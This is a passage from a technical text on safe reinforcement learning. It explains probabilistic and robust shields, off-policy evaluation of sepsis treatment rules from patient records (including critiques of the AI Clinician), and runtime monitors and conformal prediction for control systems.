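The threshold shield blocked no actions in the first task and was as strict as possible in the second. Heck and colleagues found this all-or-nothing behaviour in many of their tests. The pessimistic shield was about as strict as the one that allows only the safest actions. The incremental shields used almost the whole limit, though on the grid they still blocked about four choices in five.

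A shield without a guarantee sometimes does better than one with a guarantee. In a drone task with a 20% limit on harm, the threshold shield, which has no guarantee, allowed 91.5% of choices with 13.9% harm, while the incremental shield built from a log allowed 74.3%. However, the share of choices allowed may not reflect how well the agents did their jobs.

Keeping a history makes incremental shields slower, but they handled at least 700 decisions per second and needed less than 500 MB of extra memory. The shields in the table used a million logged steps, although about 40,000 were nearly enough in most tasks.

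### Sampling error

All these calculations assume that the transition probabilities are correct, but developers usually have to estimate them from samples. Suppose a raised dose leads to low glucose within an hour in 5% of patients, and the developers have records of 20 patients who received it. There is a 36% chance that none of the 20 had low glucose. If none did, the estimated risk would be zero, and the shield would treat the raised dose as safer than the standard one.

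Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimate with an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence. Each action then has a set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of possible transition probabilities, and the model becomes a robust MDP. The lowest risk that a rule can guarantee from state $s$ is

$$\beta(s)=\min_a\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,\beta(s'),$$

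with $\beta=1$ in unsafe states. The formula takes the worst probabilities for each action and then the best action.

This shield also keeps track of a violation budget, the probability of harm that the specification still permits. The budget starts at the overall limit. At each step, the rule proposes an action and a budget $v(s')$ for every possible next state. If the current budget is $y$, the shield accepts the proposal when

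$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,v(s')\le y \quad\text{and}\quad v(s')\ge\beta(s')\ \text{for every } s'.$$

The rule can therefore save budget in one branch to spend it in another, but the average cannot grow, even with the worst probabilities.

Suppose the pump is allowed to cause low glucose in at most 20% of patients over eight hours. Developers estimate that a raised dose carries a 5% risk per hour, with the upper end of the interval at 7%. For the standard dose, the upper end is 1%. The rule proposes a raised dose every hour.

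| Hour | Budget now | Budget left if the patient stays stable | Needed for standard doses afterwards | Decision on raised dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 14.0% | 6.8% | Allow |
| 2 | 14.0% | 7.5% | 5.9% | Allow |
| 3 | 7.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | Refuse |

In the first hour, for example, a 7% risk uses 7 of the budget's 20 percentage points. The other 13 points are shared among the 93% of patients who stay stable, so each of them has a remaining risk allowance of 14%. The earlier threshold shield would have treated all three hours alike. A shield with the same budget but a point estimate of 5% would allow three raised doses. If the true risk is 7%, the total risk would be 23.5%, which exceeds the limit.

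This shield avoids the impossibility result because the rule must assign a budget to each corridor before the delivery robot enters one. The rule can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse. Both assignments average 0.5, so either safe rule can take its one shortcut. Taking both shortcuts would require an average of 1, which the shield does not allow. The program that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested is simpler and spreads spare budget evenly, so it would give each corridor 0.5. It would then interfere with both rules by allowing each shortcut at most half the time.

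### The guarantee and its cost in data

If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, every rule that complies with the shield stays within the limit in the real system. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues set the confidence for the whole model at 95% in their experiments, so up to one in 20 repetitions of the sampling could produce a model with a wrong interval. The guarantee would not hold for such a model. The 95% confidence level does not mean that 5% of runs may break the limit.

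To be 95% confident about 1,000 uncertain transitions together, developers need 99.995% confidence in each. At that level, even 10,000 samples leave an interval of about 4.2% to 5.9% for a 5% risk. Samples also cannot prove that a transition never happens, so developers have to know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for each possible one.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, including a version of Pacman in which the player must avoid a ghost in at least 95% of runs. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. With few or moderately many samples, agents whose shields used point estimates often broke the safety limit, though they frequently earned high rewards. Agents with robust shields met the limit whenever the researchers could build such a shield, but with too few samples this was sometimes impossible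 because the worst-case risk was above the limit from the start. With more samples, the agents' rewards approached those of agents whose shields used the exact probabilities.

Four of the six tasks had a limit of 50%, far higher than most real applications would accept. Each evaluation covered only 15 runs, too few to confirm a 5% limit, so the case for the method depends mainly on the proof. The samples came from a simulator, which could supply any number of them. Sampling each of four moves 20,000 times in all 4,624 Pacman states would take about 370 million steps. The guarantee covers sampling error but not mistakes in the simulator.

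Hospital records are much sparser. The AI Clinician had about 52 examples of each combination of state and dose. Even if none of them ended in harm, an interval with 95% confidence across all combinations would still allow a probability of harm of up to about 23%. A shield that had to assume this risk every four hours could not keep the risk of harm below any useful limit.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found shields useful even with small, fixed datasets. Their shield uses intervals but applies a threshold to each action and ignores past risk. On the largest of four simulated benchmarks, with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded rules did better than the average unshielded rule. On another benchmark, rules learned from little data stayed safe but never reached the goal. When no action met the threshold,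 the shield allowed the actions closest to it. Its formal guarantee does not apply then, but the shield can still steer the rule away from the worst actions.

### Building a shield

Pranger and Könighofer provide TempestPy, a free Python library that does most of the computation. Developers still have to make several choices:

1. Decide which features of the situation matter for safety. In Pacman, the positions and directions of the player and the ghost matter, but the coins do not. Leaving out the coins removes up to 268 million combinations for each arrangement of player and ghost.
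2. Write the model, with a probability for each transition. Where nobody knows how another vehicle or person will behave, assume the worst behaviour.
3. State the unsafe condition, the limit and how many steps to look ahead.
4. Compute the risk of every action in every state and store the results in a table.
5. Write the code that converts sensor readings into a state of the model. If it picks the wrong state, the shield gives the right answer for the wrong situation.
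6. Choose what happens when the shield refuses an action. It can remove unsafe actions before the rule chooses, which requires a learning program that accepts such restrictions. It can also replace an unsafe choice afterwards, which works with any rule but can distort what the rule learns.

The number of states grows quickly as variables are added. An insulin pump model with 20 bands of glucose, 15 of active insulin and 8 of time since the last meal has 2,400 states. Adding the hour of the day raises this to 57,600, and with five possible doses there are 288,000 risks to compute. If the probabilities are estimated from samples, each combination of state and dose needs its own samples. TempestPy lists every state individually, which limits it to small models.

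Memory adds to the computation required. Cano and colleagues computed classical shields for a car on a grid of about 65,000 positions, with limits on speed, acceleration and higher rates of change. Their fastest method took 24 seconds on a laptop. When they raised the top speed and loosened some of the limits, none of their methods finished within a minute. The filters in the previous section are usually more practical for machines with many continuous variables.

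### Training, operation or both

A rule learned on a real machine needs a shield from the start, because trial and error involves trying bad actions. According to *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), a classical shield with an accurate model keeps the agent safe during and after learning.

A shield can also improve learning. In one of the simulations by Pranger and Könighofer, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an opponent. It soon learned to do this with a shield, but never learned to avoid the opponent reliably without one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) reports that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all its experiments.

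But a very cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues recalculated their shield every 1,000 runs as the agent gathered data, and had the agent ignore the shield and act at random in 5% of steps. Such random actions are acceptable in a simulator but not on a patient. Even with this exploration, the final rule in an aircraft task with a 5% threshold was unsafe in 8.3% of runs. The agent had found a mediocre route early, and the shield then kept it on that route because the alternatives had wider intervals.

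Developers who train a rule entirely in simulation can leave out the shield until operation. The rule may then perform worse than it did in training, because it has never had to work around blocked actions. In several of the tasks that Brorholt and colleagues simulated, rewards dropped when the shield changed and recovered as the agent adapted. Training with the shield and then removing it is more dangerous. The pendulum networks that Phan and colleagues trained behind a filter are an example. For most machines, the sensible choice is to use the same shield in training and in operation, and to penalise the rule in training for each action the shield blocks.

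## Estimating a treatment rule's effects from past patient records

Shields and simulators require estimates of how likely each action is to cause harm. For most drugs, the main evidence is records of patients whose doctors chose the treatment. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate what would have happened if treatment had followed the learned rule. This is harder than testing an ordinary prediction, because each record contains only the outcome of the treatment the patient received.

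### What the records must contain

The records must include every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, such as how ill each patient was. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) points out that no statistical test can confirm this, so researchers have to rely on doctors' knowledge of the disease. A factor can also be in the records but get lost when researchers summarise them. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients into 100 groups and used these to learn a treatment rule. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new rules agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

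The records must also provide coverage, meaning that enough similar patients received each treatment the rule might choose. Records seldom provide coverage for doses that doctors avoid.

Finally, the recorded actions and their times must be correct. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) notes that a recorded action may be a doctor's order and not the delivery of the drug. Long time steps can also hide the order of events. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) give the example of a patient whose blood pressure collapses, who receives a vasopressor and recovers, all within four hours. A four-hour summary can show normal pressure and a vasopressor, as if the patient had never needed the drug.

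### A harmless drug that looks harmful

Suppose a drug has no effect at all, but doctors give it mostly to severely ill patients.

| Patients | Number | Received the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 1,000 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 80 (10%) |
| Severely ill | 1,000 | 800 | 320 (40%) | 80 (40%) |
| All | 2,000 | 1,000 | 340 (34%) | 160 (16%) |

Comparing patients of the same severity correctly shows that the drug has no effect. If the records omit severity, only the last row is available, and the drug appears to double the risk of death. A rule that never gives the drug would then seem to cut deaths from 25% to 16%, although it would change nothing. Even if the drug reduced deaths among severely ill patients from 40% to 30%, it would still look harmful, because 26% of treated patients would die, compared with 16% of untreated patients.

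### Simulating patients in a fitted model

One way to estimate a rule's value is to fit a patient model to the records, for example by counting what followed each treatment in each state. The program starts simulated patients in recorded starting states, lets the rule choose their treatments, and draws each next state from the model. The estimate is the average outcome over $M$ such runs, called rollouts:

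$$\hat V_{\text{model}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}R_m.$$

Here $R_m$ is the outcome of simulated patient $m$. More rollouts reduce the random error but not the errors in the model. A rule optimised in the same model, like the EHR-MPC planner, may exploit those model errors.

Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as −100, and multiplied the score by 0.95 for every four-hour step before the end of the record. The average stay was 13 steps, so a rule under which every patient survived would score about 51. The fitted model estimated the learned rule's score at about 70, which would require every patient to survive and the average stay to be roughly half as long.

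### Reweighting the records

Importance weighting, which the section on simulation used for rare failures, needs no model of the patient. It gives more weight to records in which doctors happened to do what the rule recommends. For $N$ patients, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_nR_n,\qquad w_n=\prod_t\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_e$ is the probability that the rule would choose the recorded treatment and $\pi_b$ is the probability that doctors would. If the rule always recommends a single treatment, one disagreement reduces a record's weight to zero.

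Suppose doctors chose the rule's treatment with probability 0.1 at each of five steps. A record that matches the rule at every step has a weight of $1/0.1^5=100{,}000$, and 10,000 records contain 0.1 matches on average. There is about a 90% chance that none match, which makes the estimated survival rate zero. If exactly one matches and that patient survived, the estimate is $100{,}000/10{,}000=10$, a survival rate of 1,000%. The method is unbiased because its estimates average out to the true survival rate over many sets of records, but researchers have only one set.

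Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. This keeps the estimate between 0 and 100% but introduces some bias. If only one patient's treatment matches the rule, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

Many more records match the rule when doctors choose its treatment more often. If they chose it 80% of the time, about 3,300 of the 10,000 records would match over five steps, but only about 180 would match over 18 steps (three days in four-hour blocks).

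The effective sample size measures how much information remains after weighting:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}.$$

If 50 records have a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is $100^2/2{,}550$, or about 4, because one patient counts as much as the other 50 combined.

### Combining the model and the weights

A doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the formula

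$$V_{\text{DR}}=\hat V(s)+\rho\,\bigl[r-\hat R(s,a)\bigr].$$

Here $\hat V(s)$ is the predicted outcome under the rule, $\hat R(s,a)$ is the predicted outcome of the treatment the patient received, $r$ is the actual outcome, and $\rho$ is the importance weight. The program averages the result over all patients.

Suppose severity is recorded in the harmless drug example and the rule treats everyone. The model predicts that 20% of severely ill patients die with the drug, but the true figure is 40%. Its estimated death rate for all patients is 15%. Doctors treated 80% of severely ill patients, so each of the 800 treated has a weight of 1.25. The correction adds $800\times1.25\times0.2/2{,}000$, or 10 percentage points, giving the correct 25%.

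The estimate is "doubly" robust because it only needs either the model or the weights to be accurate. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. For example, with the same faulty model and a weight of 2 instead of 1.25, it would be 31%.

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extends the method to sequences by applying the correction at every decision, from the last to the first. The weights still multiply along the sequence, so few records can be useful when the sequence is long. In tests by Gottesman and colleagues, the learned rule appeared better than the doctors with a weighted doubly robust estimate, but not with a weighted estimate that used no model. They attribute the difference to the model's overly optimistic predictions.

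### Agreement on a wrong answer

Suppose researchers apply all three methods to the harmless drug without knowing how ill the patients were. A model fitted to the records predicts that 34% of patients would die if everyone received the drug. Half of all patients received it, so weighting counts each treated patient twice and also gives 34%. The model's average error is zero, so the doubly robust method makes no correction and gives the same figure. For a rule that never gives the drug, all three methods give 16%. The true figure is 25% under either rule.

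Increasing the number of records from 2,000 to two million would narrow the confidence intervals, but the three methods would still give the same wrong estimates.

Published comparisons can have this weakness. Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, studied rules for ventilator settings and found that removing repeated text from doctors' notes improved the rules' estimated value. The improvement appeared with four estimators, including all three types described here, so a quirk of one estimator is an unlikely explanation. But all four used records from the same database, MIMIC-III, and could share any confounding in it. Zhao recommends treating agreement between estimators as a diagnostic and still examining the assumptions they share.

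### The AI Clinician's training and evaluation

The best-known use of these methods is the AI Clinician, the sepsis rule that Festor and colleagues later tested on four dosing hazards. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built it from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from a Boston teaching hospital. They used 80% of the admissions to estimate how patients moved between the 750 states after each combination of fluid and vasopressor, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times. They then used a standard algorithm to find the treatment in each state that maximised survival at 90 days.

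They repeated this 500 times with different samples and groupings of patients. They scored each rule on the other 20% of admissions using weighted importance sampling and chose the one with the highest lower confidence limit. Choosing the best of 500 rules inflates the chosen rule's score on the data used to choose it, so the more important test was on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. There the rule's median score was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The rule recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

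Survival counted as +100 and death as −100, so a score of 84.5 corresponds to a hospital death rate of about 8% or less. The actual rate was 16.4%. By this estimate, different doses of two familiar treatments would have halved deaths from the disease, though Komorowski and colleagues themselves say that 10 to 15 years of attempts at new treatments for it had failed. Such a large effect is a reason to suspect the estimate.

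To avoid discarding every record with a disagreement, they scored a softened version of the rule, which follows the original recommendation 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the 24 alternatives. But if doctors were equally likely to choose the recommended treatment or the one they gave, a single disagreement still cuts a record's weight to about 1/2,400 of what agreement would give it. The few records that match the rule at almost every decision therefore still dominate the estimate.

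### The critics and the replies

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had examined this kind of evaluation on the same database a few months earlier. Of the 3,855 patients in their test set, only 25 had records that matched their learned rule throughout. If 4 of 25 patients died, the true death rate could be anywhere from 5% to 36%. The 25 were also unusual, with stays averaging 3.7 four-hour steps instead of 13. Even for a rule that always chose the doctors' most common treatment, only 167 records matched.

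In one of their weighted comparisons, never treating anyone came out as the best rule. The only records that matched this rule came from patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and these patients were already less ill. Weighting can correct for that only if some very ill patients also went untreated, and probably almost none did. Their learned rule tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients for a related reason. Those patients usually received aggressive treatment and often died, so the algorithm selected minimal treatment, which had almost no recorded failures.

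Komorowski and colleagues had also reported that patients whose doses were closest to the AI Clinician's recommendations had the lowest death rate. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own learned rule, for a rule that recommended random doses and for one that recommended no treatment. Most recommended doses were small compared with the largest doses in the records, so the distance from the recommendation mainly reflected how much of the drug a patient had received, and sicker patients received more.

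Jeter and colleagues noticed the same warning sign in the AI Clinician's own results, where giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 models. They argued that weighting leaves out difficult cases in which the rule and the doctors disagree, while those patients' deaths still count against the doctors. They also built their own version of the rule from 5,366 patients and showed a case in which it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure.

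In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the score for giving no drugs came from the healthiest patients. They argued that this bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. That answers the suspicion that the rule scored well by withholding drugs. But the weighting could still favour patients who did well for other reasons, and they do not report an effective sample size, which would help to show whether it did.

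They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended treatment. This is reasonable coverage for one decision but not for a sequence. If doctors chose the recommended treatment 5% of the time, five matches in a row would occur in about one record in three million. In another check, they simulated the doctors' treatment in the fitted model and got a death rate of 22.47%; the actual rate was 22.5%. The model learned from those doctors' choices, so this is little evidence that it is accurate for different choices.

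The reply is more convincing about the attempted reproduction. Jeter and colleagues included only patients who had received both drugs, which excluded the decision of whether to start them, and one patient's chart cannot show how often a rule goes wrong. Their claim that the weighting shaped the training is also mostly mistaken. Komorowski and colleagues used the weighting only to score finished rules, although it did influence which of the 500 they chose. Both sides agreed that the AI Clinician was not ready to direct treatment.

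### When to start vasopressin

A later study covered more hospitals and a simpler decision. Patients in septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to learn a rule that chooses each hour whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined survival with blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. They tested the rule on another 628 patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 other hospitals.

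| In the 227 other hospitals | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The rule's estimated reward, calculated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 California patients, the difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129), which was too uncertain to show whether the rule was better. In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors acted as the rule recommended (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

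Some of the results depended on choices in the analysis. The findings were no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. When the researchers gave later rewards slightly less weight, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, with an interval that included 1, the value for no effect.

### Checks before believing an estimate

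Coverage comes first, because without it the other checks have little data to use. Of the 2,362 patients in the vasopressin study who received the drug at some point and would also have received it under the rule, only 338 (14%) started it in the recommended hour. Researchers can improve coverage by restricting the rule. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 19 situations in which doctors treated similar patients differently, and let their rules depart from common practice only there. The effective sample size was between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Even with good coverage, two of their three rules recommended no treatment for the patients with the lowest blood pressure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that some of these patients were beyond saving, so treatment appeared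 to make no difference.

The next check is how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the result. One measure is the E-value. If a risk ratio, inverted if necessary so that it is above 1, is $RR$, then

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR(RR-1)}.$$

When deaths are common, researchers often approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio. For vasopressin this gives $\sqrt{0.81}=0.90$, or 1.11 when inverted, and an E-value of 1.46. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with a 46% increase in both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death. An increase of 27% in both would be enough to make the confidence interval include no effect. The records lacked the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control, and either might be associated that strongly with both.

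Another method sets a limit, $\Gamma$, on how much a hidden factor can multiply the odds of receiving a treatment, and calculates the range of results this allows. For the harmless drug with severity missing, the ranges are:

| Limit on the hidden factor | Deaths if everyone received the drug | Deaths if nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| None allowed ($\Gamma=1$) | 34% | 16% |
| Doubles the odds ($\Gamma=2$) | 27–42% | 12–22% |
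| Triples the odds ($\Gamma=3$) | 24–47% | 11–26% |

At $\Gamma=2$ the drug still looks harmful. At $\Gamma=3$ the ranges overlap, and the records are no longer enough to tell which choice is better. In this example, severity actually multiplied the odds of treatment by 16, so a cautious researcher who asked doctors how they used the drug would have allowed for at least a factor of 3.

With several decisions, the ranges quickly become too wide to be useful. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) narrows them when hidden causes mainly affect one decision. In a sepsis simulation where the true factor was 5, its method could still distinguish treatment with and without antibiotics at assumed factors up to 5.6. A simpler method could do so only up to 1.75.

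The next step is to test the rule at other hospitals, which can reveal that it depends on one hospital's habits but can't reveal a bias that all the hospitals share. When Kalimouttou and colleagues also adjusted for differences between hospitals and intensive care units in a Pennsylvania health system, the odds ratio was 0.87 (interval 0.75 to 1.01).

Researchers should then test the rule on later years, because treatment changes over time. Zhao warns that randomly dividing patients into training and test groups hides such changes, since both groups come from the same period. Researchers developed the vasopressin rule from records up to 2023, but the data they used to test it at other hospitals ended in 2020, so those tests included no patients treated after the training period.

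The last check, agreement with randomised trials, is the only one that can expose a bias common to all the records. The AI Clinician's advice to use less fluid and more vasopressor resembles strategies that trials have tested. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, report that one large trial of restricting fluids and another of giving less fluid with earlier vasopressors found no reduction in deaths. The trials applied one strategy to everyone, so an individualised rule might do better, but their results make it hard to believe that it would halve deaths. Studies of patient records disagree about early vasopressors, and *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* attributes the disagreement mainly to confounding by severity and inconsistent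 definitions.

For vasopressin and similar drugs, *ABC'S of AI* cites a combined risk ratio for death of 0.95 from trials (interval 0.87 to 1.04) and considers the learned rule's apparent benefit larger than expected. The approximate risk ratio of 0.90 from the records is within that interval, so the trials don't rule it out. The trials also suggest that timing might matter. In a trial of 778 patients, vasopressin did not reduce deaths overall, but among patients with less severe shock, 35.8% of those given vasopressin died within 90 days, compared with 46.1% of those on norepinephrine alone, according to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*. But *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that patients in the VANISH trial started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16 µg/kg/min.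 That is earlier than the learned rule's median, and VANISH found no overall reduction in deaths either.

This comparison is more informative if researchers first use their method to estimate an effect that a trial has already measured. If they estimate from the records that restricting fluids saves many lives, but the trial showed no benefit, the difference roughly indicates the bias to expect when they use the same method to evaluate a new rule.

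The VASSPR trial tests when to start vasopressin. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, it assigns hospitals to start the drug when the dose of other vasopressors reaches either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min. If earlier treatment saves lives, fewer patients should die under the lower threshold. Both thresholds are fixed, so finding no difference would be evidence against treating all patients earlier, but it would not rule out a benefit from choosing the time for each patient.

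## When the checking model leaves out what causes the harm

Every checking model leaves something out, usually harmlessly, but an omission matters when it makes the check pass an action that injures someone. Patient records, for example, can lack the factor that explains both a treatment and its outcome, and the early diabetes simulators left out daily changes in insulin sensitivity. Collecting more data reduces the sampling error in a model's probabilities but does not add a variable that nobody recorded.

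### Six kinds of omission

| What is wrong | Example | How it shows in operation | Does a wider margin help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parameter | The road allows less braking than the model assumes | The car slows less than predicted | Yes, if the margin covers the true value |
| A missing variable | The model ignores exercise, which makes insulin act more strongly | Prediction errors recur under the same conditions, such as after every run | Partly, but the margin must cover the worst case all the time |
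| An unmodelled actor | A child runs out from behind a parked car | Usually not at all until the actor appears | Driving more slowly helps, but keeping further from known objects may not |
| The estimate of the current state | A sensor puts an obstacle 10 metres too far away | Sensors disagree or the estimate jumps, but a constant error may not show | Yes, if engineers have a reliable limit on the error |
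| The specification | The rules forbid collisions but not driving in a closed lane | Every check passes, and the first sign is a complaint or an injury | No |
| The backup action | The car pulls over with a person underneath it | Only after the backup has started | No, and the backup will act more often |

Suppose a child steps out 8 metres ahead of a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². From 10 m/s the car needs 13.3 metres to stop, so it hits the child. From 5 m/s it needs only 4.6 metres.

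A safety margin can't correct a specification that protects the wrong thing. For example, a car can stay three metres from every traffic cone and still drive through a work site.

### A filter that works as designed on a wet road

In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 20 m/s is 40 metres from an obstacle when its filter refuses to let it hold its speed and brakes fully. The filter assumes braking of 6 m/s², which would stop the car in 33.3 metres. If the road allows only 3 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at

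$$\sqrt{20^2-2\times3\times40}\approx 12.6\text{ m/s},$$

or about 45 km/h. The filter made no mistake in its own terms. Every command it allowed had passed the test, and it applied the brakes when its rule required.

The test continues to pass for a while after braking begins.

| Time since braking began | Speed | Gap left | Stopping distance in the model | Real stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
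| 0 s | 20.0 m/s | 40.0 m | 33.3 m | 66.7 m |
| 0.5 s | 18.5 m/s | 30.4 m | 28.5 m | 57.0 m |
| 1.0 s | 17.0 m/s | 21.5 m | 24.1 m | 48.2 m |

After half a second the car still appears to be inside its safety envelope. Comparing speeds reveals the problem sooner, because the model predicted 17.0 m/s at that point and the car is doing 18.5. But the car is already braking as hard as it can, so the warning makes no difference.

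The same warning would be useful if it came earlier. Braking fully for half a second when the obstacle was 100 metres away would reveal the poor grip with about 90 metres left, and the car would need 57 metres to stop. Engineers could instead assume a braking deceleration of 3 m/s² from the start. The filter would then prevent the car from holding 20 m/s at any gap below 76.7 metres, up from 43.3 metres, and this limit would apply on dry roads as well as wet ones.

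### Monitors derived from a proof

The simplest way to detect a mismatch is to calculate the difference between the measured next state and the predicted one,

$$r_k=x_{k+1}-\hat f(x_k,u_k),$$

and raise an alarm when it is too large. Someone has to decide what counts as too large. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.2 m/s, a braking rate calculated from two readings half a second apart can be wrong by 0.8 m/s². An alarm that tolerates this error can miss a road that allows 5.2 m/s² instead of 6, on which the car needs five more metres to stop.

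ModelPlex, a method for building monitors, derives the test from the safety proof. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, start from a proof that every run of a model $\alpha$ is safe. The monitor then tests whether at least one run of the model could have led from the last measurement $x$ to the new one $x^+$:

$$\langle\alpha\rangle\,(x^+=x).$$

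The angle brackets mean "after some run", whereas the square brackets in the safety theorem mean "after every run". Inside the brackets, $x$ stands for the value at the end of the run. In one example, a quantity $x$ grows at the rate $x^2+x$. A reading of 2 followed by a reading of 3 fits the model, but a reading of 2 followed by anything lower does not. Before the system starts, a program turns the condition into ordinary arithmetic and proves that the safety proof covers any transition that passes.

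Suppose the proof for the car allows for any full-braking rate from 3 to 6 m/s². Half a second of full braking must then reduce the speed by 1.5 to 3 m/s. If the speed falls by only 1 m/s, the car is in conditions the proof does not cover.

ModelPlex also produces a monitor for the controller. Platzer describes this monitor as sitting between the controller and the actuators, where it can veto a command and start a safe fallback, as in a Simplex system. A violation of the modeled physics can be detected only after it has happened, but Mitsch and Platzer's recovery proof assumes that the fallback acts from the state in which the deviation began. On the wet road, half a second has already passed when the violation is detected.

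Their 2018 version adds limits on sensor error and on disturbances such as wheel slip. This is difficult because sensors often don't measure the quantities that determine whether the model is accurate. The car can't measure grip directly. It can infer grip from how its speed changes during braking, but at constant speed, wet and dry roads can produce identical readings.

### Acting safely under several models

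An engineer who doesn't know the grip in advance can prepare a model for each possibility. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, give each candidate model its own control rule and safety proof. In operation, the learned rule may choose only actions that every remaining candidate permits:

$$A_k=\bigcap_{m\in M_k}A_m(x_k),$$

where $M_k$ is the set of candidates at step $k$ and $A_m(x_k)$ is the set of actions that model $m$ permits. After each step, monitors compare the observed motion with every candidate, and the program drops those that do not fit.

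Suppose the car brakes at 3 m/s² in one candidate model, for a wet road, and at 6 m/s² in another. The car must at first leave room for the longer stopping distance. If it then slows at 6 m/s² when it brakes, the program drops the wet-road model and the car may drive closer to obstacles. One version of the method favours actions that help rule out models, such as a short test of the brakes, because fewer candidates mean fewer restrictions.

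Fulton and Platzer also provide standard methods for creating candidate models. Each method changes the equations, the control rule and the proof together, so that the new model comes with its own guarantee. Engineers normally create these models before operation because the proofs take a lot of computation.

The approach no longer assumes that one particular model is right, but it does assume that the right one is on the list. If the road allows only 1 m/s², both candidates are wrong. The approach also needs at least one action that all the remaining candidates permit. If the program permanently drops the wet-road model after a dry stretch, the car has no protection when it reaches a wet bridge.

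### Conformal limits on perception errors

A model with the right physics can still approve a harmful action if a camera system misjudges where the car or aircraft is. Conformal prediction replaces the single best estimate of the state with a set of possible states. In a common version of the method, a program:

1. Runs the perception network on calibration images for which the true state is known.
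2. Gives each image a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true state.
3. Sorts the $n$ scores and takes the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as a cut-off.
4. For each new image, keeps every state whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 825 calibration images and $\alpha=0.05$, the cut-off is the 785th smallest score. If $C(o)$ is the set of states for image $o$ and $s$ is the true state, then

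$$\Pr[s\in C(o)]\ge 1-\alpha.$$

This holds however inaccurate the network is, since a poor network simply produces larger sets.

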